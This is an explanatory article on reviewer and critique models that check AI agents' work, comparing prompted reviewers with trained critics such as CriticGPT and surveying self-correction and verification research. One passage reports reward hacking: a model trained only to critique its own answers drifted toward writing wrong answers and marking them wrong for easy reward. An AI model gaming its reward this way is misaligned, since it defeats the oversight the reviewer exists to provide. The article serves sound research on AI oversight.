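# Trained critique models and prompted reviewers in AI agent pipelines

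## What does a reviewer model do in an agent pipeline?

A reviewer model examines the work of another model and returns a critique, a verdict or a score. The work usually comes from an AI agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools to open files, run commands or browse the web and then acting on the results. Code review is the best documented use of reviewer models, because agents now write code faster than people can read it. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, code output per engineer at the company grew 200% in a year and review became a bottleneck.

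Such a reviewer can be either a prompted reviewer, which is a general model with instructions to review, or a trained critic, which is a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) have been adjusted for reviewing. Training requires data, computing time and upkeep, so it is worth doing only if it provides something that good instructions cannot.

### From bug report to merged fix

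A web shop crashes when a customer opens the page of a discontinued product. An author agent (the agent whose work is under review) receives the bug report, searches the code, edits two files, runs some tests and submits a patch, which is a list of added and removed lines. The full record of its actions and tool outputs is called its trajectory. The reviewer gets the bug report, the patch and sometimes the trajectory. It might report that the patch fixes the product page but leaves the same crash in the shopping basket. The patch is then sent back for revision, discarded or shipped.

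*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes one such loop. Three reviewers read the patch without seeing each other's reviews. A fourth, the meta-reviewer, weighs their evidence and accepts or rejects the patch. After a rejection, the author agent applies the suggestions to the existing fix instead of starting again. After an acceptance, it rereads the patch and corrects any subtle bug it finds. The loop runs for at most two rounds, so any change from the last revision ships without review.

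Pipelines differ in whether a human must approve a change. Anthropic's code review product comments on changes but leaves approval to a human. Since the company began using it, the share of its code changes with substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes a layered process in which automated checks and AI reviews come first and the need for human approval depends on risk.

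### Outputs and uses

A written critique describes a fault and, at its best, identifies its location and the change needed. A verdict is an accept or reject, though the reviewer prompt in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) also permits "uncertain". A score is a number. For example, one prompt in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) instructs a model to compare a patch with a reference solution and rate the patch from 1 (fails to address the problem) to 5 (functionally equivalent). A reviewer that mainly grades or states preferences is a judge, and one that mainly reports whether an attempt succeeded is a verifier.

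A reviewer model's output can inform a human's decision, guide the author agent's revision, or select among attempts. In best-of-N selection, for example, an agent makes N attempts and the reviewer picks one. Selection works as long as the better attempt gets the higher score, even if the accompanying text is nonsense, but revision requires text that the author agent can act on.

Recognizing a correct result and explaining what is wrong with a faulty one are separate abilities in a reviewer, and in one study the stronger author model mostly needed the first while the weaker one needed the second. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 100 edits to diagrams written in TikZ, a drawing language, with up to five rounds of revision and human ratings of the results. One reviewer returned little more than a similarity score, computed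 against images that humans had already marked as perfect. With this reviewer, the stronger author, Gemini 3 Flash, went from about 75 perfect edits to as many as 85, because the loop stopped once an edit was right. A deployable reviewer would not have those images to compare against, so 85 is an upper limit rather than an estimate of what one would achieve. The weaker author, a Qwen model, started at 20 to 24 perfect edits and reached 33 to 36 with detailed written feedback, but only 28 to 30 with cruder signals.

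Critiques that read well are not always useful. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) kept the draft and the revising model fixed and replaced a smaller critic with a larger one. A judge model rated the larger critics' critiques more highly, but on average the revisions barely improved. The revisions did improve when they kept the critique fixed and used a larger revising model. Training a judge doesn't guarantee that its critiques will help. In *CompassJudger-2* (2025), every model that revised its answers using CompassJudger-2's critiques improved, but critiques from another trained judge, RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B, often made the answers worse.

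Scores can also be used to train other models, and a model that supplies scores for training or selection is called a reward model. Here too, a more accurate reviewer can be less useful. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. With one judge, GPT-OSS-20B, training on ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, although ratings lowered the judge's accuracy in all four settings where the paper measured it. Ratings separate answers that a true-or-false verdict leaves tied, and training uses those differences.

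In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI argue that over-sensitivity is acceptable in a reward model but not in a reviewer that developers use, because false alarms during training don't waste anyone's time.

### What "prompted" covers

A prompted reviewer can be given detailed instructions. The prompt in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* makes official test results decisive and forbids rejecting a patch merely because it is large, though the reviewers sometimes misread the evidence anyway. A rubric, or list of criteria, can tie the judgement to particular points. Tools can also improve reviews. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole code repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

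Then there are repeated passes. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, describes three tiers of a commercial service:

| Tier | Reviewers | Filter | Issues caught (GitHub's estimate) | Median cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | Vote | 57% | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 3 | Another reviewer checks the findings | 61% | $1.18 |
| Max | 8, across three models | Another reviewer checks and combines the findings | 67% | $7.90 |

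Max costs about forty times as much as Lite and catches ten percentage points more. The comparison is rough because GitHub tested Max on internal code and the other tiers on a much wider set. The checking reviewer can open files outside the proposed change, which helps it identify false alarms. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that the app could crash if a product was missing, but a separate file showed that the app already handled that case.

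### What "trained" covers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights so that it reproduces example reviews. *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) first used SFT to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on the outputs of a stronger model, GPT-5.5, a method called distillation. GPT-5.5 compared successful and failed attempts to fix the same bug and explained why each succeeded or failed, and 10,390 of these analyses became the training examples.

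Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, such as two critiques of the same patch, with the better one labelled. It raises the probability of the better critique relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no examples to copy, only a way to score what the model produces. Hu and Chong gave their verifier +1 when its verdict agreed with the software tests and −1 when it did not. They used a common method, GRPO, which samples several outputs for the same input and compares each score with the group's average:

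advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four critiques of one draft score 8, 6, 6 and 4, the mean is 6. Training makes the critique that scored 8 more likely and the one that scored 4 less likely. The two that scored 6 match the mean, so training doesn't push their probability up or down.

A model can also have a scoring head, a small added component that outputs a single number instead of the next word. Many reward models have this form. They take little compute to run because they read the attempt only once to score it, but they give the author agent no explanation.

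A reviewer model need not be small. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) presents GPT-5-Codex, a version of its flagship model at the time with specific training in code review, which runs the code and its tests while reviewing. The same underlying model both writes and reviews code, unlike CriticGPT, the dedicated critique model that OpenAI published in 2024. Outsiders can rarely tell how much practice at reviewing a supposedly general model had during training, so a "prompted" reviewer may also have had some training for the job.

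### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a patch contains 10 faults and a reviewer raises 8 objections, 6 of which are right. Precision is the share of objections that are right, 6/8 or 0.75. Recall is the share of faults that the reviewer finds, 6/10 or 0.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) or 0.67, and it drops sharply when either is low.

Nobody has a full list of the faults outside a constructed example, so companies use substitutes for one. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) counts a review bot's suggestion as correct if the merged code incorporates it. This measure is practical, but a busy developer may ignore a real bug or accept a harmless suggestion just to finish the review.

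F1 also weights precision and recall equally, though they are seldom equally valuable. Trębacz and colleagues propose that a deployed reviewer should raise a finding only when it is worth the reader's time. They multiply the chance that the finding is right by the loss it would prevent, then subtract the effort of checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm. Under that rule, a reviewer should leave some real faults unreported. OpenAI accepted a modest loss of recall in exchange for better precision.

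In studies of verifiers, the "positive" cases are usually the successful attempts, so high recall means that the verifier seldom rejects good work. Because this doesn't measure how often the verifier catches bad work, evaluating it also requires the recall of failures, which is the share of failed attempts that it rejects.

*From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) studies a system that answers plain-language questions about road-crash data. Its judge accepted 225 of 242 correct results, for a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.87. It also accepted 33 of the 55 wrong ones, so its recall of failures was only 0.40. Its accuracy was 83%, compared with 81% for accepting every result. When the system revised its answers based on a model judge's critiques, it fixed two and broke two.

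A reviewer model can also improve in ways that its accuracy doesn't show. In Hu and Chong's test set of 43,445 coding attempts, 66% had succeeded, so a reviewer that approved every attempt would be 66% accurate. The table compares their three models with that baseline.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Recall of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 66% | 0% |
| Starting model, prompted | 57% | 0.3% |
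| After SFT | 66% | 62% |
| After SFT and RL | 78% | 64% |

The prompted model rejected 51 of 14,704 failed attempts. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it caught more than 9,000 failed attempts but also rejected a third of the successful ones, so its overall accuracy was about the same as that of a reviewer that approves everything.

### What a fair comparison requires

To measure what training adds, an experiment has to compare a trained critic with a prompted reviewer that starts from the same model. Both must get the same information and the same inference budget, which is the computation spent on reviewing, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), passes or dollars. Otherwise, the trained critic may win because it could run the tests, or the prompted reviewer because it had eight tries.

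Even two prompted reviewers can easily end up with unequal token budgets. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) compared ordinary review with review guided by a prepared kit. On 44 coding tasks, the patches resolved 33 without review, 33 after guided review and 32 after ordinary review. Guided review used an average of 62,529 output tokens, compared with 45,898 for ordinary review, so if guided review had clearly done better, it would have been hard to tell whether the kit or the extra tokens were responsible.

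Few comparisons of training with prompting meet all three conditions. Kim and colleagues found that a trained critic of 8 billion parameters beat a prompted one of 120 billion, but because the two were different models, the result does not isolate what training adds to a given model. Trębacz and colleagues report that a reviewer with dedicated training outperformed GPT-5 even when GPT-5 had repository access, but they do not state how much computation each reviewer used. Hu and Chong come closest, since their trained and prompted reviewers shared a starting model, judged the same trajectories and made a single pass each. But their prompted reviewer was weak, accepting nearly everything and often failing to give its verdict in a readable form, and they left comparisons with frontier models for later work.

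## Is criticising work easier for a model than doing it?

A Sudoku takes perhaps half an hour to solve and a minute to check. Much of the case for reviewer models rests on the hope that an agent's work is also easier to check than to do, so that a model can catch mistakes it could not have avoided. Experiments support this only for some kinds of work. If it were generally true, a general model with good instructions would often be a good enough reviewer. Experiments also suggest that a model can detect a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it, so critique training could still improve the explanations.

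### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, distinguished three abilities: generation (writing an answer), discrimination (telling whether an answer contains flaws) and critique (describing a flaw in words). They used supervised fine-tuning to train language models on all three together, mainly with summaries of one aspect of a passage. In one example, the passage is a tale about a king called "Minecraft Steve". The summary describes the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

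A summary, a yes-or-no verdict and a sentence of criticism can't be compared directly, so Saunders and colleagues measured all three by the quality of the answer that results. For generation, they took the average quality of a single answer. For discrimination, the model wrote two answers and kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed. For critique, the model wrote two answers and a criticism of each, a human judged how valid and how serious each criticism was, and the answer with the less serious criticism was kept. They could then compare the chosen answer with an ordinary one from the same model. In this comparison, choosing at random scores 50% and choosing perfectly scores at most 75%.

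They repeated this on four artificial tasks where a program could check both answers and critiques: adding six-digit numbers, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula (3-SAT), alphabetising words, and answering multiple-choice questions about a text. In the addition task, a critique had to identify a wrong digit and give the correct one.

Choosing among a model's answers by its own verdicts or critiques beat taking a single answer, except where the model could not do the task at all, so the models could detect faults in their own work. Choosing by verdict worked better on the summaries and logical formulas, while choosing by critique worked better on the sums and reading questions. On summaries, the advantage of verdicts was about the same for small and large models. The artificial tasks showed no consistent trend with model size.

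The result on summaries is interesting because the same weights produced both the verdicts and the critiques. If a model's verdicts pick the better of two summaries, say, 70 times in 100 and its critiques pick it only 60 times, the model must contain some information about quality that its critiques leave out. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concludes that models "know" about some problems that they can't or don't articulate. The critiques had an advantage over the verdicts in this comparison, since a human threw out the invalid ones.

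Saunders and colleagues raise a more mundane explanation for part of the gap. The discriminator might recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to be poor. It would then choose well without detecting any particular fault, so critique training could not make it state one.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though people found those summaries harder to criticise. Only the larger models could use critiques to improve their summaries. But generating several rewrites without critiques and choosing the best seemed to work at least as well, so the critiques may not have justified the extra computation.

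### A formal version of the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a generation-verification gap for any pair of models. Let f be the model that generates answers, g the model that verifies them, and J the average score on the task. Then

gap(f, g) = J(f's answers after filtering by g) − J(f's answers)

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets it right four times, for a score of 40%. The verifier keeps five of the answers, three of which are right, for a score of 60%. The gap between the two scores is 20 percentage points. A verifier that accepts everything has a gap of zero, however accurate it looks on a test set full of good work. Hu and Chong's prompted verifier, which accepted nearly every coding attempt, would have a gap close to zero.

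A strong generator leaves little room for improvement, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap:

relative gap = gap / (maximum score − J(f's answers))

In the example this is 20/60, or one third. They compute it for each question and then average over questions.

Song and colleagues tested several families of open models, sampling 128 answers per question and having the same model score them. On mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from checking themselves, although they could solve some of the problems. With suitable scoring prompts, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining. When different models were paired, a stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, because its remaining errors are harder to detect.

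Two other tasks show that ease of checking depends on the model as well as the problem. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point at every model size, even for a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't remember a fact when answering is unlikely to remember it when checking. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, the only Qwen-2 model to gain from checking was the 72-billion-parameter one, which went from 8.8% correct to about 26%, even though these puzzles should be much easier to check than to solve. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training data included examples of checking mathematics but few of checking Sudoku. If they are right, training models to check could help even where checking is easy in theory.

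### The self-correction debate

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the models of the time usually made their answers worse by reviewing them. If checking were easier than doing, the reviews should have improved the answers. The researchers asked a model to answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again using the review. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. For the results in the last column, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

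| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should retry. This helps a lot on a multiple-choice test, since each retry rules out an option. Without the correct answers to guide retries, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones on GSM8K more often than it fixed wrong ones.

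Huang and colleagues found two other unfair comparisons. In one study of a constrained writing task, self-correction had raised the score from 44 to 67, but the review instructions contained requirements that the first prompt had left out. When they added these requirements to the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8 and review lowered the score to 75.1. They also tested debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and a simple majority vote scored 88.2%.

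These failures could come from not finding mistakes or from not being able to fix them. To separate the two, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one, a model sorting four words alphabetically drops "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best model tested, gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, 53% of the time. Models that were told where the mistake was could usually repair the answer, and performance rose on all five tasks. A small classifier trained on other tasks also located mistakes better than a large prompted model, which is early evidence for training.

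Much of this is now history. Reasoning models, which train to write out long working before they answer, often stop and correct themselves partway through. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, offers an explanation for why older models did this so rarely. He gave 14 models without such training the same error in two forms, once as part of the user's message and once as part of the model's own reply. He then measured

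blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model recovers from 80% of users' errors and 28% of its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The 14 models averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89%, so the models had the necessary knowledge but weren't using it. Tsui traces the failure to training data. In most of the ordinary SFT datasets he examined, at least half of the examples contain no correction markers such as "wait" or "however", while a typical example in two large sets of reasoning-model output contains dozens or more. Fine-tuning on only 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%.

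This suggests a simple precaution for a prompted reviewer, which is to present the work in a fresh conversation as somebody else's. The reviewer will still miss some errors. Tsui planted most of these errors. When he showed models errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, presenting them as the user's, they caught only 4% to 11%. They may have been unable to catch the rest whether the errors were presented as their own or the user's.

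Skill at solving problems does not guarantee skill at locating errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models that solve mathematics problems well still struggled to identify the first wrong step in a student's solution, even with a correct solution to compare it with.

### Training one model to do both

If criticising and doing draw on the same knowledge, practice at one should help with the other. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RL on mathematics problems. In the usual RL step, which the paper calls a first-order rollout, a model writes several answers to one question. In a second-order rollout, the model writes several critiques of one answer, each ending in a verdict. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.7 for a correct verdict.

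The comparison covers three versions of a model trained on the same problems: one practised only answering, one only critiquing, and one both. Every version had first learned the critique format from 1,339 examples written by GPT-5. The table shows average results for Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of mathematics problems. Half of the answers in the verdict test were right, so guessing would score 50%.

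| Training | Problems solved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 41.6% | – |
| Critiques only | 48.3% | 73.8% |
| Answers only | 56.7% | – |
| Both | 59.3% | 78.6% |

Training the model to critique, with no reward for answering, improved its own answers by almost seven points. Training it on both tasks gave the best result in each column. Smaller Qwen models showed the same pattern, with margins of two to three points.

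This counts against building a critic that only criticises. A critic seems to benefit from continued practice at the task it reviews, so a developer who can train the author agent might do better to train one model for both jobs. GPT-5-Codex, for example, both writes and reviews code. A separate critic still makes sense when the author agent is a commercial model whose weights the developer cannot change.

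A margin of a few points is weak evidence about reviewers in general, because the models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters and worked only on mathematics.

Training on both also converged more slowly than ordinary RL, so the gain came partly from extra computation. The main results give no verdict score for the model that practised only answering, so they don't show how much of the reviewing ability would have come from solving problems alone. A developer choosing between a strong general model and a trained critic needs to know this.

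The test also covers only part of what a critic does. Yang and colleagues scored the final verdict, not the reasoning behind it, so they measured what Saunders and colleagues call discrimination. A critique that locates the error in the wrong step still counts as correct if the answer is wrong.

Critique-only training had another weakness when the model critiqued answers it had just written. It drifted towards writing wrong answers and marking them all as wrong, because an easy verdict earned the same reward as a hard one. Critiquing a fixed set of prepared answers worked better. Joint training avoided the problem because wrong answers lowered the model's reward.

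### Are better authors better reviewers?

The results of Song and colleagues and of Saunders and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at checking work, at least on average. Judging research proposals is a harder test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

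Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks. Baig and colleagues think future models could match human researchers, and Fable 5 already reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions.

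With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. The human figure is also an estimate, calculated as if different researchers had scored the two proposals in each pair. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* was also posted, objected that neither side had much chance to think, because the researchers spent roughly ten minutes per proposal and the model used few tokens and had no web search. Still, the leading models should have scored well above chance if skill at agent work carried over strongly to judging proposals.

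Models do much better at carrying out research. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on a fixed problem while a separate coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 beat the best human expert attempts, reaching the same score with less than half the experimental computation. *TasteVal* also differs from *TASTE* in the feedback it provides, since each experiment returns a result that can correct a bad idea. In *TASTE*, the model must predict which idea experts will prefer. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its labels are also human opinions, taken from conference reviewers' soundness scores.

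### When checking is cheap

Checking is easiest when a single counterexample is enough to prove the work wrong. One unsatisfied clause proves that a solution to a logical formula is wrong, and one input that crashes a program proves that the program has a bug. The reviewer can use any search method, and anyone can confirm what it finds. Approval is harder, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

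Omissions take more work to find. In the web shop example, one test reveals the remaining crash, but somebody has to think of testing the shopping basket, and nothing in the changed lines suggests it. The reviewer has to work out what a complete fix would include, which is much of the author agent's job. Omissions are easier to find when the reviewer has the full source. The models of Saunders and colleagues could compare each summary with a short passage, and most of the critiques they wrote were about missing content.

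Questions of taste may have no counterexamples. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed with one another only about 53% of the time before discussion, and 68% of the time on confident judgements afterwards. A critic trained on such labels will learn some of their noise. Saunders and colleagues also point out that criticism can lead to questions as hard as the original one. For example, checking a plan for climate change may require economic forecasts that are no easier to evaluate than the plan.

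Long trajectories are hard to check even when each step is simple. Tyen and colleagues found that asking a model to check every step separately made it more likely to report mistakes in reasoning that had none. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm on 64% of flawless 50-step trajectories (1 − 0.98^50). To bring that down to about 10%, it would have to wrongly object to only 0.2% of sound steps.

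## What did CriticGPT show about training against prompting?

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained in 2024 to critique code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared it with ChatGPT prompted to do the same job. Both models started from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and received the same prompt, which the researchers had tuned by hand to suit ChatGPT. The study therefore comes closer than most to isolating the effect of critique training. The models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show how well current reviewers work.

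ChatGPT was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model learns from people's comparisons of a model's responses. CriticGPT was trained in much the same way, with critiques as the responses. The comparison is therefore between training to write critiques and training to be a general assistant.

OpenAI wanted the critic to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT's mistakes were getting subtler and the contractors were missing some of them. In one test case, ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also accept files in another folder whose name started the same way. CriticGPT quoted the line, explained the flaw and suggested a safer function. It also criticized the code for opening the file only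 for reading, which was hardly a problem.

### Planting bugs

To make most of CriticGPT's training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had just caught it in code review. McAleese and colleagues call this tampering. In their example, a function returns a list of n empty lists. The original code creates a new list each time, while the tampered code repeats a single list n times, so editing one of them changes them all. The tampered code runs without errors and even looks tidier.

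Contractors also had to check that the bug was hard to find. They ran a current critic on the tampered code three times, and it was supposed to miss the bug at least once. If it never did, they tried a trickier bug. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably subtler. OpenAI replaced the critic twice during data collection, so contractors tested their bugs partly against prompted ChatGPT and partly against an early CriticGPT.

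The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the tampered code, three from models and one made from their own description of the bug. They scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, and whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem. Contractors tended to overrate their own descriptions, though they occasionally admitted that a model's was better.

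A planted bug gives the rater a known error to check the critique against. With ordinary code, a critique may make an obscure claim about a library that the rater can't verify, or miss a serious bug that the rater has also missed. Many ordinary answers have no serious bug, so there is little to learn from critiques of them. Raters agreed more often about whether a critique caught the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or nitpicking. They also agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a known bug.

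McAleese and colleagues tested whether tampering mattered by training critics only on comparisons of unmodified code. These critics did far worse on both natural and inserted bugs. The researchers suspect that disagreements among raters produced a poor reward model, which trained a poor critic. This evidence is weaker than that for their main results because GPT-4 graded the comparison and no human evaluation followed.

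The dataset was modest in size. Dividing the paper's token totals by its averages gives about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones, with three or four model critiques for each.

### From rankings to critiques

The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and added as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons to its training data as the computing budget allowed. They then trained the "RL-only" critic against this reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL method that limits how much a model changes at each step.

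The RL-only critic made few claims, and critiques with more claims catch more bugs. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, which runs when the critic is used and needs no further training. Critiques consist of quotations from the code followed by comments, so the procedure can make the critic pick another passage to criticise by inserting the marker that opens a quotation.

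The search starts by forcing a quotation and sampling four critiques. The reward model scores them and the best two go forward. The program forces a further quotation at the end of each and samples four continuations, which makes eight new critiques, and it repeats this step twice more. That gives 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques in all. The winner is the one with the highest value of

reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

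Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.5 and one with five comments has a score of 0.9. A length modifier of 0.1 adds 0.1 for each comment, so the short critique ranks higher, with 1.7 against 1.4. With a modifier of 0.3, the long one ranks higher, with 2.4 against 2.1. Users can raise the modifier to miss fewer bugs or lower it to get fewer false alarms. The settings in the study produced between two and five comments on average, and the headline results for CriticGPT use the setting that averaged four.

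### The trained critic against prompted ChatGPT

McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on held-out inserted bugs and on natural ones, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes that an earlier rater had caught. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find.

On inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and both CriticGPT and prompted ChatGPT caught many more of the bugs than the human reviewers did. On natural bugs, CriticGPT had a moderate advantage over prompted ChatGPT. Contractors preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons and to human ones in 62.8%. The 69% interval around the 62.7% figure runs from 59.6% to 65.8%. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide but still above 50%.

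The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent around fifty minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse than CriticGPT mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular libraries or the bugs were hard. The reviewers were typical of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, but better reviewers surely exist.

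The researchers estimated that prompted ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to match the RL-only critic at catching inserted bugs. They trained models of many sizes, starting at about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining computation, measured how often each missed an inserted bug, and extended the trend. They call this a naive extrapolation. The estimate also calls for caution because inserted bugs are the kind of bug the critic had been trained on and ChatGPT had not.

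On natural bugs, the result depends on which versions are compared:

| Trained critic | Prompted baseline | Result on natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| RL only | ChatGPT | Critic makes fewer false or petty claims but can be less comprehensive |
| RL only | ChatGPT with less training | Critic is better on both |
| RL and search | ChatGPT | Critic is better on both |
| RL and search | ChatGPT with the same search | ChatGPT becomes more comprehensive but can't reach the critic's precision |

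The first row goes against the case for training. McAleese and colleagues give two reasons for this result. The RL-only critic was more conservative, so it gained precision and lost recall. It was also trained with far less data and computation than ChatGPT, a production model.

The researchers checked the second reason by training another version of ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, for about as long as they had trained the critic. They even chose the version of this baseline that caught the most inserted bugs. The RL-only critic still had higher precision and recall than the baseline on natural bugs. So with similar amounts of training, critique data makes a better code critic than general assistant data does.

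For a developer, though, the first row may be more relevant. Someone else has already paid to train the general model, so the practical alternative to a trained critic is the full-strength assistant with a good prompt. Compared with that baseline, critique training alone improved precision but could reduce recall somewhat.

The bugs that contractors chose to insert also affected which errors the critic learned to report. The RL-only version did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and the researchers found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors seldom inserted.

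The search gives CriticGPT 28 samples to choose from, so comparing it with ChatGPT without the search mixes the effect of training with the effect of a larger inference budget. The last row of the table is a fairer comparison, and CriticGPT is still more precise there. But the baseline in that row is not purely prompted, because a reward model trained on the contractors' rankings picks its critiques. Some of the benefit of critique data is evidently available without changing the weights of the model that writes the critiques.

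McAleese and colleagues also looked for the gap between verdicts and critiques that Saunders and colleagues had found on summaries. They trained classifiers to tell tampered answers from untampered ones. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The performance of a trained yes-or-no classifier therefore did not set an upper limit on what a critic could find.

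### People working with the critic

In the team experiments, contractors opened a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often kept the comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's. At the same level of comprehensiveness, the teams made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone did at any search setting.

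People working with CriticGPT mostly filtered its critiques. The teams' critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's alone, and raters preferred them to an unassisted person's in 60.4% of comparisons, about the same as the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone. The filtering was also imperfect, since trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem, as OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges.

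Later experiments at Google DeepMind suggest that the format of the help may have been part of the problem. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check facts in AI-written sentences and showed them different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw only the AI's search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unassisted raters on sentences the AI got wrong. CriticGPT's comments are closer to this second format, since they give the contractor a conclusion to accept or reject.

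When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with more experienced raters, the evidence no longer improved accuracy, and showing them the full output, including the verdict and confidence, reduced it. It is unknown whether the same would have happened to OpenAI's contractors, because code review is a different task and the CriticGPT study did not follow them over time.

### Errors in "flawless" data

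McAleese and colleagues also ran the RL-only critic on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had marked "flawless". Most of these were not code, so the critic had little relevant practice. Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

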